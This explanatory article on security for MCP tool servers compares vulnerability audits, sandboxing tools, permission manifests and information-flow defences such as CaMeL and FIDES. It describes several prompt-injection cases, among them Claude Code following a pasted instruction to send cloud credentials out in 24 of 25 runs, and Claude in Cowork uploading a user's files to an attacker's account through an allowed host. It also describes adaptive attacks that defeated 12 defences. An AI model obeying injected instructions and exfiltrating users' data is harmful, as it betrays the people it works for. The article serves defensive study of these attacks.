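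Some faults affected the machine that ran the tests. One server deleted files outside its workspace, and another started processes without limit.

### Six programs on the same 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues also ran five other programs on their 273 servers, so the comparison is not affected by differences in which servers were selected. One of the five, ToolFuzz, tests whether an agent can use a tool correctly. The team asked Claude Sonnet 5, a general language model, for a verdict on each tool.

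| Program | Servers flagged, of 273 | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 |
| ToFu | 118 | |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, code analysis | 48 | 36 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 46 | 23 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed with an agent | 11 | 7 |

Together the programs flagged 206 of the 273 servers, about three-quarters, but the flagged servers are not necessarily all vulnerable. The team reviewed ToFu's reports by hand before arriving at its count of 118, whereas most of the other figures are raw alerts.

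Raw counts reveal little, and CodeQL is the clearest example. It found only one of Hou and colleagues' 32 known flaws, yet it flagged more than a third of the servers here. The two teams used different sets of queries, and many of the alerts that Ananto and colleagues examined were unrelated to tool arguments, such as those about sensitive-looking variable names in logs or disabled certificate checks. The Cisco scanner flagged 29 of its 46 servers only because words in the descriptions matched its rules. A tool described as sending email can match such a rule even if its developer wrote it carefully.

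ToFu reported nothing on four of the 11 servers that VIPER-MCP confirmed as vulnerable. In all four, the supposed exploit used a tool whose purpose is to run code, and Sun and colleagues exclude such tools from their definition of a flaw. Either VIPER-MCP doesn't apply the exclusion reliably, or the team removed such cases by hand in its own survey.

VIPER-MCP also failed to confirm an SSRF flaw in one of the 273 servers. Its code analysis found the path, but its agent then called the tool with an ordinary public address, which did not trigger the flaw. Sun and colleagues, who developed VIPER-MCP, had already confirmed the flaw, and their list of CVEs includes the same server with the same type of flaw. Ananto and colleagues note that the agent's choices vary from run to run, so their count for VIPER-MCP is probably too low.

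ToFu's own results also vary between runs. Three identical runs gave 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. Of the servers that other programs flagged but ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran. On one server, 122 of the 123 tools the team ran failed because they required a login. A fuzzer that tries one input at a time is also poor at finding races, such as the gap between checking a path and opening the file. Reading the code is a better way to find them.

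### Shell commands in one audit, file paths in another

The three audits disagree about types of flaw almost as much as about numbers:

| Type | MCP-BiFlow: 118 paths | VIPER-MCP: 66 CVE entries | ToFu: 253 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands or code | 111 | 34 | 3 |
| Path traversal | 0 | 23 | 64 |
| SSRF | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Database queries | 5 | Not covered | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 1, both SSRF and path traversal | 179 |

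Much of ToFu's low count for commands probably comes from how it tests JavaScript servers. It can't detect which programs they start, and it checks for shell characters only in arguments whose names suggest a command. In the flaws described earlier, the dangerous value was usually a file path, a branch name or a namespace. If a JavaScript server put such a value into a shell command, ToFu could easily miss it. MCP-BiFlow found this type of flaw most often, with 97 of its 118 paths ending in calls that run commands.

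MCP-BiFlow's lack of path traversal findings is harder to explain, because it found nearly all of the ten file-access flaws among the 32 known flaws in its test. The team may have passed over path traversal because it focused on the highest-risk reports, and running a command is usually worse than reading a file. Path traversal is also hard to judge, because a tool that opens any file the user names may be doing its job. This is a flaw only if the tool was supposed to stay within certain limits, which are often stated only in its description or settings. ToFu takes these into account.

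VIPER-MCP's more even mix suggests that both command injection and path traversal are common. But its proportions are also biased, because they cover only flaws that an agent could be induced to trigger and that later received a CVE.

### How common are the flaws?

Other surveys give still more varied answers. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran code scanners on 222 Python servers and found at least one weakness in 191 of them. The table sets this result and BlueRock's SSRF scan beside the three audits:

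| Survey | Servers | Share with a finding | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | At most 0.3% | An agent triggered the flaw, with an observable effect |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 | 0.6% | Reviewers confirmed a path in the code |
| BlueRock | Over 7,000 | 36.7% | A potential SSRF flaw |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 | 43% | Reviewers reproduced a bug of any type |
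| Kumar and colleagues | 222 | 86% | A scanner reported a weakness of any type |

The choice of servers alone can change the share with confirmed flaws more than tenfold. VIPER-MCP confirmed flaws in at most 0.3% of the servers in its own survey but in 4% of the 273 servers collected by Ananto and colleagues. The larger VIPER-MCP survey presumably includes many abandoned experiments and servers that never started, which lower the percentage because they are counted even though no agent could test them. All 273 servers in the smaller collection had at least ten stars and at least one working tool.

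Ananto and colleagues' 43% would also fall under a narrower definition. Excluding reflected output and log injection leaves 80 bugs, which affect at most 80 servers, or 29%. The share is lower if any server has more than one of these bugs.

BlueRock's figure differs most sharply from the confirmed counts, since it concerns a single type of flaw. Bishop Fox describes the same problem as "systemic" across 2,500 servers, roughly 36.7% of 7,000. Hou and colleagues confirmed only two SSRF paths in more than twice as many servers, and Ananto and colleagues confirmed seven bugs in 273. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, the research found many servers that fetch addresses without limits. Unrestricted fetching is a reasonable warning sign, but whether it puts anyone at risk depends on who can choose the address and what the server can reach.

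Review can reduce such a number considerably. One of ToFu's 60-second runs produced 38 SSRF candidates, while the final list from all its runs has seven bugs. BlueRock's figure may be a fair estimate of how many servers need a closer look. It is probably much too high as an estimate of how many an attacker could exploit, while Hou and colleagues' two paths are almost certainly too low.

The newest survey, *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), analysed 10,121 servers in November and produced 27,123 reports of potential flaws, far more than the earlier surveys. Analysts checked 150 of these reports, from 100 servers, and reproduced 124. If the same 83% of all the reports were real, there would be more than 22,000 flaws. The sample may not be typical, however, because it had 1.5 reports per server and the whole collection had 2.7. The survey also used a different standard for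 confirming a flaw. An analyst had to reproduce the reported effect, but did not have to persuade an agent to cause it.

About 31% of those reports involve a chain of tools. In the team's example, one tool refuses certain commands, but another can write a script that contains them, and the first will then run the script. The analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 chains they checked. The final tool did not produce the effect on its own in any of the 19, which is good evidence that the combination was responsible. An audit that examines each tool separately would miss these cases.

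All of these surveys except BlueRock's examined published code, which may not be what people run. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) instead tested 414 servers reachable over the internet, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received entries in GitHub's advisory database. If each affected a different server, 16% of the servers tested would be affected. That figure may not hold for the many local servers that never accept a connection from outside.

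Studies differ even on the number of published MCP flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 CVE records and kept 24 as genuine MCP flaws in servers, clients or software kits. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found 116 records in the same month and kept 35, although they considered only open-source servers. Counting is difficult partly because "MCP" has other meanings, so a simple search finds many unrelated flaws.

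### The missing count of return-side exposure

MCP-BiFlow traces data in both directions, but all 118 of its confirmed paths end in an operation, such as a command or a query, rather than merely with outside text reaching the model. The 32 known flaws used to test it also include no purely return-side flows. It found 30 of the 32, so this result is little evidence of how well it would find a tool that only passes on outside text or reveals private data.

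The other two audits don't fill this gap. VIPER-MCP looks only for values that reach a sensitive operation. ToFu's 115 cases of reflected output concern what a tool returns, but the returned text is the requester's own input. Five of its bugs involve data leaving a server. The check for these looks for a tool that reads a sensitive file and then sends something over the network, so it would miss a tool that returned the file to the model.

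Zha and colleagues come closer, because a chain in their analysis can pass through the conversation between two tool calls. But they assume the attacker is a user who can call the tools, whereas the attacker in the GitHub and Supabase attacks was a stranger whose text the model happened to read.

Willison's three conditions apply to the whole agent, so a useful survey would have to examine which combinations of servers people connect to one agent and what permissions they grant. Counting every tool that returns outside text would be easy but nearly useless, because the count would include almost every server that reads web pages, tickets or logs.

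## Sandboxes and network limits around the server

Audits miss flaws, and a later release can break a check that used to work. An operator can therefore assume that some check in the server's code will fail, and have the operating system or a network proxy limit what the server can access. A sandbox is such an enforced limit on a program's files, processes and network connections.

Most local servers run without one. The client may ask the user to approve a tool call, but the process that carries it out usually has all of the user's file permissions, as Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, point out. They replayed the `git_add` flaw, which let a requester stage files from outside a repository, on an unpatched copy of the reference Git server:

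1. Without a sandbox, the server returned the contents of a planted credential file.
2. In a sandbox limited to the repository and the software Git needs, staging an ordinary file still worked.
3. In the same sandbox, the harmful call failed with a permission error.

The code was equally faulty in all three runs. Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 flaws this way, but they counted a flaw only if the sandbox contained it, so this is not a 100% success rate for sandboxes. A language model also drafted the file limits, and the team did not measure their accuracy.

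Hard limits also help when the model has no reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt included routine setup steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter for injected text had nothing unusual to detect.

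### What each layer leaves open

| Layer | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file system with named writable directories | Changes to files anywhere else | Reading private files, and damage inside the writable directories |
| Separate low-privilege account | Access to the user's private files | Files that every account may read, and network traffic |
| System-call limits | Kinds of operation the server never needs | Harmful uses of the operations it does need |
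| Container | The files and processes the server can see | Directories the operator shares with it, and flaws in the kernel it shares with the host |
| Virtual machine | The same, with a separate kernel | Shared directories, and any credentials inside the machine |
| Proxy with a host allowlist | Connections to unlisted hosts | Anything the server sends to a listed host |

A program makes a system call when it asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something such as open a file or start another program. Linux's seccomp filter refuses chosen system calls, and its Landlock feature restricts a process to certain directories and network ports. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two in a sandbox that needs no administrator rights.

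They put its startup time at about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 30 for lightweight wrappers such as bubblewrap, 100 for a small virtual machine, 200 for gVisor (which places a substitute kernel between the program and the real one) and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. These differences matter for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. A tool server usually starts once per session, so its operator can accept a slower start in exchange for stronger isolation.

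File and network limits depend on each other. A server with open network access can send out every file it can read, and a server that can write anywhere may be able to undo its network limits.

### Anthropic's sandbox runtime

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced sandboxing for Claude Code. Anthropic also open-sourced the underlying runtime, whose `srt` command can wrap any program, including an MCP server, without a container.

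The runtime enforces its limits with each system's own tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The limits also apply to any program the wrapped program starts. By default, the runtime allows reading almost everywhere and writing only in named directories. Anthropic placed a proxy outside the sandbox as the only route to the network, and the proxy compares each connection's host name with an allowlist.

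The first releases had a serious bug. The runtime did not properly enforce the network limit if the settings listed no allowed hosts, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug in December 2025.

Claude Code's version has gained several protections since then. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the proxy looks up each allowed host name and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to the user's own machine or the cloud metadata service. The sandbox also stops commands from editing Git hooks, shell start-up files and Claude Code's own settings, even in a writable directory. Read access is still broad by default and includes credential files, so users have to list any they want to protect.

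### One directory and one web service

Suppose Ana runs a made-up server that keeps notes in `/srv/garden` and gets the weather from `api.example.com`. Her private files are in `/home/ana`, and she has installed the server's program outside `/home`. A settings file for the runtime could look like this:

```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "denyRead": ["/home"],
    "allowWrite": ["/srv/garden"],
    "denyWrite": []
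  },
  "network": {
    "allowedDomains": ["api.example.com"],
    "deniedDomains": []
  }
}
```

Her client then launches `srt --settings garden.json garden-server` instead of `garden-server`. Now suppose the server has all three kinds of flaw described earlier:

| Flaw | Test value | Result | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | `fern; date` | `date` runs, under the same limits as the server | Delete the notes, or send them to `api.example.com` |
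| File path | `../../home/ana/taxes.txt` | The operating system refuses to open the file | Read files outside `/home` |
| Web address | `http://192.168.0.10/status` | The proxy refuses the connection | Request any page on `api.example.com` |

The sandbox limits what the injected command can do, but it does not prevent the injection. The command can still destroy everything Ana wanted the server to manage, so a backup would help her more than another rule.

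The file limit works whether the requester uses `..`, a symbolic link or a nested `.git` file. But if Ana had a second private directory at `/srv/garden-letters`, the server could read it, since she blocked only `/home`. Claude Code's settings now let users block a large area and re-allow one directory inside it. This is safer because it also covers private directories created later.

The proxy should also stop redirects to internal addresses, because it checks each new connection the same way it checks the first. However, Claude Code's proxy accepts an allowed hostname that resolves to a private office network, because companies host internal sites there.

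A server like fetch-mcp has to read any public page, so it needs a proxy that accepts public hosts and refuses internal ones, rather than a short allowlist. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guide suggests Smokescreen, an open-source proxy of this type, to operators who run MCP clients on a server.

Ana's settings are short partly because she installed the program in advance. *Sandbox Mode*, from the documentation for the agent toolkit Freeact, wraps the reference filesystem server in `srt` but launches it through `npx`, which downloads the package first. Its settings therefore have to allow access to the package registry and writes to npm's cache directory, neither of which the filesystem server itself needs.

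### Permission manifests in AgentBound

In Ana's case, the user works out what the server needs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the first part of that job to the server's developer, as Android does with mobile apps. The developer ships a manifest, a file that lists the server's capabilities in a fixed vocabulary. Ana's server would declare `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`, `mcp.ac.filesystem.write` and `mcp.ac.network.client`.

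The developer can also add permissions known in advance, such as access to `api.example.com`, the only host this server contacts. The developer can't fill in the directory yet because they don't know where Ana keeps her notes. When the server starts, the user approves specific permissions, such as write access to `/srv/garden`. If the agent asks for a permission outside the declared capabilities, AgentBound stops the server from running.

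AgentBound enforces the permissions with a Docker container that includes only the approved directories and environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and keys). It looks up the approved host names once, allows their IP addresses in the container's firewall and blocks all other network traffic. An attacker therefore has no second lookup to exploit, but a service that changes its address may become unreachable until the server restarts. AgentBound doesn't yet have fine-grained enforcement for other capabilities in the vocabulary, such as the camera and the clipboard.

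To see whether developers would have to write manifests by hand, the team had language models generate them for 296 popular servers. About 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 74% read files and 49% wrote them. The team sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, but only about a quarter replied. Its main accuracy figure, 80.9%, comes from those replies. The percentages correspond to 17 manifests accepted, 4 rejected and 4 still under discussion, so the figure appears to be 17 out of the 21 that were decided.

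A second test compared the generated manifests for 48 servers with ones that two of the researchers wrote. They agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. Easy decisions raise this figure, because most servers plainly don't need most of the 17 capabilities. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers. Most of the differences were capabilities that the model had left out, and a sandbox built from such a manifest would block something the server needs.

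Bühler and colleagues also tested AgentBound on deliberately malicious servers, a harder case than servers with unintended flaws. It kept one server from reading a private SSH key and stopped two others that secretly switched to a different web host. It could not stop an SQL injection, because the server was allowed to use its database. It also failed against a tool description that contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfer went through a permitted service.

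The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup, depending on the server and the machine. After that, file, network and environment operations took less than a millisecond longer on average.

AgentBound appeared in the proceedings of a software engineering conference in July 2026, but MCP has not adopted manifests. In October, Huang and colleagues proposed a similar addition to the protocol, a field called `fs_scope` that would state which files each tool may read and write. These limits would be tighter than AgentBound's, which cover a whole server, but harder to enforce, because a server's tools normally share one process and the operating system applies its limits to the process.

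### Servers that run outside the sandbox

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) stresses that a sandbox works only if every relevant action passes through it. In several agent products, the sandbox covers the commands the agent runs but not its MCP servers.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and, when turned on, covers only shell commands. Local MCP servers still run with the user's full access. Docker's sandboxes isolate the agent, but according to Docker's documentation, its tool launches local stdio servers on the host machine. A user who has turned on a sandbox could reasonably believe that the filesystem server runs inside it.

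Anthropic tried the stricter arrangement in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, by running local MCP servers inside a virtual machine, but later moved them out. Servers inside were hard to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine changed, and some needed to reach programs on the host, such as databases. Cowork now treats a local server like any other software the user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. This is reasonable for a server from a trusted developer, but a mistake in how that server handles file paths can still expose the whole home directory.

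By contrast, the *MCP configuration reference* for Microsoft's code editor VS Code describes a sandbox for individual local servers, with named writable directories and allowed domains much like those in Ana's file. The user has to enable it for each server, and it doesn't work on Windows. For other hosts, a user can wrap the server in `srt` or run the whole host application in a container.

### What a permitted connection can carry

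A sandbox that limits network access can still let data reach an attacker through an allowed destination. In a case Anthropic later described, an outside researcher reported that a file in a Cowork user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork can't work without. Anthropic acknowledged that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" and the data was still exfiltrated. The promise in its 2025 announcement that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" was therefore too strong.

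The company fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It now treats each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because listing a host permits everything that the host's service can do. An entry is therefore very broad if anyone can open an account on the site and upload files.

Some proxies, including Docker's and Sandlock's, can also match the method and path of a web request. Such a rule could let a server read issues on a code-hosting site but not create pull requests. To apply these rules to encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt it, so Sandlock requires the sandboxed program to trust a certificate that the sandbox supplies. A proxy that decrypts traffic can read everything the server sends, including passwords, so the operator has to protect the proxy too.

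A server's own credentials are a separate problem. Claude Code can now mask a credential, so a sandboxed command receives only a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value in requests to approved hosts. An attacker who steals the placeholder gains nothing. But a harmful request to an approved host still gets the real credential, so masking a GitHub token would not have prevented the pull request that revealed a salary. Preventing that kind of leak requires giving the token fewer permissions.

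Limits around the server do not change how returned text affects the model. A sandboxed Kubernetes server still returns the log line with the stranger's instruction, and the model may respond by calling a different server with different permissions. Wang and Zheng suggest dividing the agent's task into stages with separate sandboxes. One stage reads untrusted content without network access, and the stage with network access never receives that content. This separates Willison's three conditions, but Wang and Zheng concede that a single legitimate step often needs all three.

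### Broken tools and fewer prompts

Sandboxes are partly a response to approval fatigue. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut prompts by 84%. This is much more convenient for users but only indirect evidence of safety, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the removed prompts would have stopped something harmful, or whether users read the remaining ones more carefully.

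VS Code automatically approves a server's tool calls when the server's sandbox is on, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment. This is reasonable for a tool that can only change files in one project. It is a poor choice for a server that sends email or manages a cluster, because the sandbox permits the calls that could do harm, and the user no longer sees them before they run.

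Strict limits also stop legitimate programs from working. Docker commands don't run inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from it, even to allowed hosts, because they ignore the proxy. On macOS, some command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud fail when they check a site's certificate. The documented remedy is often to exempt the program, which then runs with the user's full access.

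Exemptions and extra permissions accumulate in sandbox configurations. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, a guide by the software company makandra, blocks reading of the home directory and then re-allows 13 paths, including a second project and the settings of a GitLab client. It also exempts every Git command from the sandbox. The guide calls this "a reasonable default", and each entry probably fixed a real problem for someone. But repository settings can make Git run other programs, and the exemption lets those programs run outside the sandbox too.

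Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing. An administrator can make it exit instead by turning on the `failIfUnavailable` setting. Anyone who relies on the sandbox in place of approval prompts should do this.

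## Tracking where returned data came from

A sandbox that permits connections to GitHub would normally allow both a pull request about the Pacman game and one that reveals the owner's salary. A host application could tell them apart if it tracked where each piece of data came from and who may see it. This is called information-flow control, and its basic rules are much older than language models.

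### Denning's rules for combining labels

The classic account, from 1976, is by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. She gives each file, variable and user a security class, or label. `A → B` means that information may flow from class A to class B, and `A ⊕ B` is the class of anything computed from both. If a program computes a value from `a` and `b` and stores it in `c`, it is secure only if this holds for their classes:

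`a ⊕ b → c`

For example, a report that draws on a medical record and a financial record may go only into a file whose class covers both. The combined class is the least strict class that is at least as strict as each record's class. If every pair of classes has such a combination, and the set has a least strict and a strictest class, the classes form the lattice in Denning's title.

Denning also described a flow that involves no copying, which she called an implicit flow. Suppose `b` starts at 1 and a program runs `if a = 0 then b := 0`. Anyone who sees `b` afterwards knows whether `a` was 0, even if the program skipped the assignment.

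*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to agents, with one label for secrecy and another for trust. The secrecy label can be a list of people who may read the data. When an agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either item is untrusted.

### A web page, a private file and an email tool

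Suppose Ana asks an assistant to compare the prices on a plant nursery's web page with her file `budget.txt` and email the result to Ben. Only Ana and Ben may read the file. The model reads everything in one context, so any tool call it writes gets the combined label of all that it has read. Before each email, the host checks two rules that Costa and colleagues propose:

- The tool call must be trusted.
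- Everyone who will receive the message must be allowed to read the data behind it.

| What the model has read | Combined label | Email to Ben | Email to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Allowed | Allowed |
| The request and the web page | Untrusted, anyone may read | Refused | Refused |
| The request and the file | Trusted, only Ana and Ben may read | Allowed | Refused |
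| All three | Untrusted, only Ana and Ben may read | Refused | Refused |

If the web page contains an instruction to send Ana's budget to a stranger, both rules block the email, even if the host doesn't recognise the instruction as an attack. The trust rule would also have blocked the `kubectl_scale` call that followed the hostile log line and the pull request that followed the stranger's GitHub issue.

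The last row also blocks the email that Ana asked for. Dropping the trust rule would allow the email, and the secrecy rule would still keep the budget from strangers. But a hostile page could then make the agent send Ben anything. A better solution is to keep the page out of the context in which the model chooses its tool calls. Two systems from 2025 do this, both building on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text.

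### CaMeL writes the plan first

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its main parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model extracts information from untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and stores each extracted value with tags. With made-up function names, Ana's program might look like this:

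```python
page = fetch_html("https://example.com/prices")
price = ask_quarantined("What do ten ferns cost?", page)
budget = read_file("budget.txt")
send_email("ben@example.org", f"Ferns: {price}. Budget: {budget}")
```

The planning model writes all four lines before the server fetches the page, so an instruction on the page can't add a fifth line or change Ben's address. It may alter the quarantined model's output, but that can change only `price`.

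A fixed plan doesn't help if the plan puts an untrusted value in a sensitive place. If Ana had asked the assistant to email the address on the nursery's page, a hostile page could have supplied any address. CaMeL's tags therefore record where each value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks them against a policy before each tool call. The policy could accept text from a web page in the body of an email but not as the recipient.

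*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this design to agents that operate a computer and states that it stops outside text from derailing the plan only as long as the quarantined model has no control over which steps run.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The first is Denning's implicit flow. CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter when the program assigns to the variable, but not when a secret causes it to skip the assignment. The second gap is outside the interpreter, where ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels restarts failed runs. Whether the policy blocked each run can therefore reveal a secret one bit at a time.

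An attacker can exploit either gap only through a program written in a particular way, and one who can't reach the planning model would probably struggle to get such a program written. The gaps still matter to anyone who relies on CaMeL for a strict guarantee. Garby and colleagues offer a small programming language in which every value has a label, with computer-checked proofs that the labels prevent such flows. The proofs don't cover what an observer can learn from a program that fails to finish.

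### FIDES hides only what would change the label

In Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, the model chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, rather than fixing the whole plan in advance. It can see some of the results. The host keeps a label for the conversation so far. If a result has a stricter label, the host stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

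FIDES can label each field of a result separately. If the help desk trusts its own ticket numbers and statuses but not its customers' messages, the model might see this:

```json
{
  "id": 118,
  "status": "open",
  "message": "#read_tickets_0.message#"
}
```

The model can pass the variable's name to another tool, and the host fills in the text just before the call. The conversation keeps its trusted label because the model never reads the message. The host can then require a trusted call and a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text in the body, which would let Ana's email through.

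When the model needs information from a variable, it can call `query_llm`, which has a quarantined model summarise the text or extract a detail and stores the answer in another variable. It can also read the variable directly with `inspect`, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label, which may block later calls.

FIDES deliberately does not track implicit flows. Its labels follow data that the agent passes along, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after an agent has read something secret. The trade-off is sensible for most office work, though perhaps not where the fact that an agent contacted someone is itself sensitive.

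### Results on AgentDojo

Both teams used *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. Its four simulated settings are an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) summarise CaMeL's results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

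For FIDES, Costa and colleagues report the share of tasks completed in each setting when nobody was attacking. The last column comes from separate runs with attacks and leaves out cases that the team judged harmless or wrongly scored. All the runs used OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
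| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

The label checks stopped the attacks on both agents, and the hidden variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. Costa and colleagues call the loss "modest", which understates it for GPT-4o. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. They acknowledge that the extra calls to `query_llm` take time and tokens but don't say how much.

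The zeros also depend on how the team assigned labels. It marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used that field. An operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from, so the result shows only that the checks work when the labels are right. The count also excludes attacks that altered a text but not the agent's actions. A false fern price in Ana's email would be one such attack.

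CaMeL's checks may also reduce task performance more than its overall score suggests. Garby and colleagues found that turning on its policy checks halved its score on the banking tasks. Their own agent, with enforcement always on, scored about as well as CaMeL without checks and resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

Work from 2026 suggests that the trade-off remains with newer models. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that helps an agent recover after a refused call. On a different benchmark, the system stopped all 720 attacks and completed 64% to 77% of tasks. Versions with the protection off completed 90% or more, but 30% to 40% of attacks succeeded. *SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control to agents that use a web browser. It reports a cost of $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

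### Defences that depend on the model

Developers can avoid these drawbacks by training the model to ignore injected instructions or by filtering the text it reads. Neither defence needs labels, and developers can often add a filter to an existing agent in an afternoon.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and keep revising their text until it gets through. The defences included special prompts, extra training, classifiers that flag suspicious text, and hidden signals meant to reveal an injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Adaptive attacks got past all 12, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. One of the 12 marks text with delimiters, as hosts often do with logs.

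Five members of Nasr's team also worked on CaMeL, so they have some interest in seeing rival defences fail. But the team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models such defences are meant to protect. The team still considers classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Models also resist injection to some extent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In coding tasks, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate is lower, which suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, but an attacker who can post a hundred issues on a public repository still has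 a good chance of succeeding.

Label checks should be harder to defeat, because the host refuses a forbidden call however persuasive the text was. An attacker would have to find a wrong label, a gap in the tracking or a harmful action that the policy allows. But Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested such systems mostly on fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of testing that made the 12 defences look strong.

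An adaptive test targeted Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. With a small open model, Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. This is encouraging, but the test used only one hand-written attack template and did not include CaMeL or FIDES.

### When everything becomes untrusted

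Combining labels can only make them stricter, so an agent that works for long enough may end up unable to do anything. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, known as label creep. The ordinary agent's drop from 93% to 20% on the Slack tasks is an example, and FIDES has the same problem. In one Slack task, the model listed the channels although the user had already named the right one, which needlessly made the conversation untrusted.

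Better design can help. Gregory and colleagues found that a system's size and the way it distributes tools strongly affect how labels spread. An operator could, for example, give the tools for reading the web to a separate agent. But Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent the loss, and systems also need ways to relax labels.

A more precise tracker can also help by attaching to each tool call only the labels of the data that influenced it. *Sightline* (2026) estimates this influence. On one agent, it removed half the label creep, and a policy like that of FIDES blocked all 34 attack calls in the test. With only 34 calls, though, the true failure rate could still be several percent, and an attacker may learn to fool the estimate.

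Finally, a developer can deliberately relax a label. If a value from a web page matches an entry in a short allowlist, the host can reasonably treat it as trusted from then on. The guards described in earlier sections can therefore also justify changing a label. In Garby and colleagues' language, each such change requires an explicit `endorse` command, so a reviewer can find every exception.

Agents that keep data between conversations need to save its labels too. *SPA* (2026) stores a label with each saved item, so untrusted text stays untrusted when the agent retrieves it in a later conversation. It also gives a quarantined model's output the combined label of all its inputs. Otherwise, an attacker could get hostile text labelled as trusted by having the model summarise it.

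### When the next step depends on a stranger's text

Some tasks can't be planned without reading the data. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks in this category, but more than 40% in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these by design, because the file could come from an attacker.

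Their reply is to let the model learn only a small, fixed amount about the text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check recent emails and add a calendar event if someone has requested a meeting:

1. The host stores the emails in a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers one question about them, yes or no: is there a meeting request?
3. The planning model reads the answer. If it is yes, it continues.
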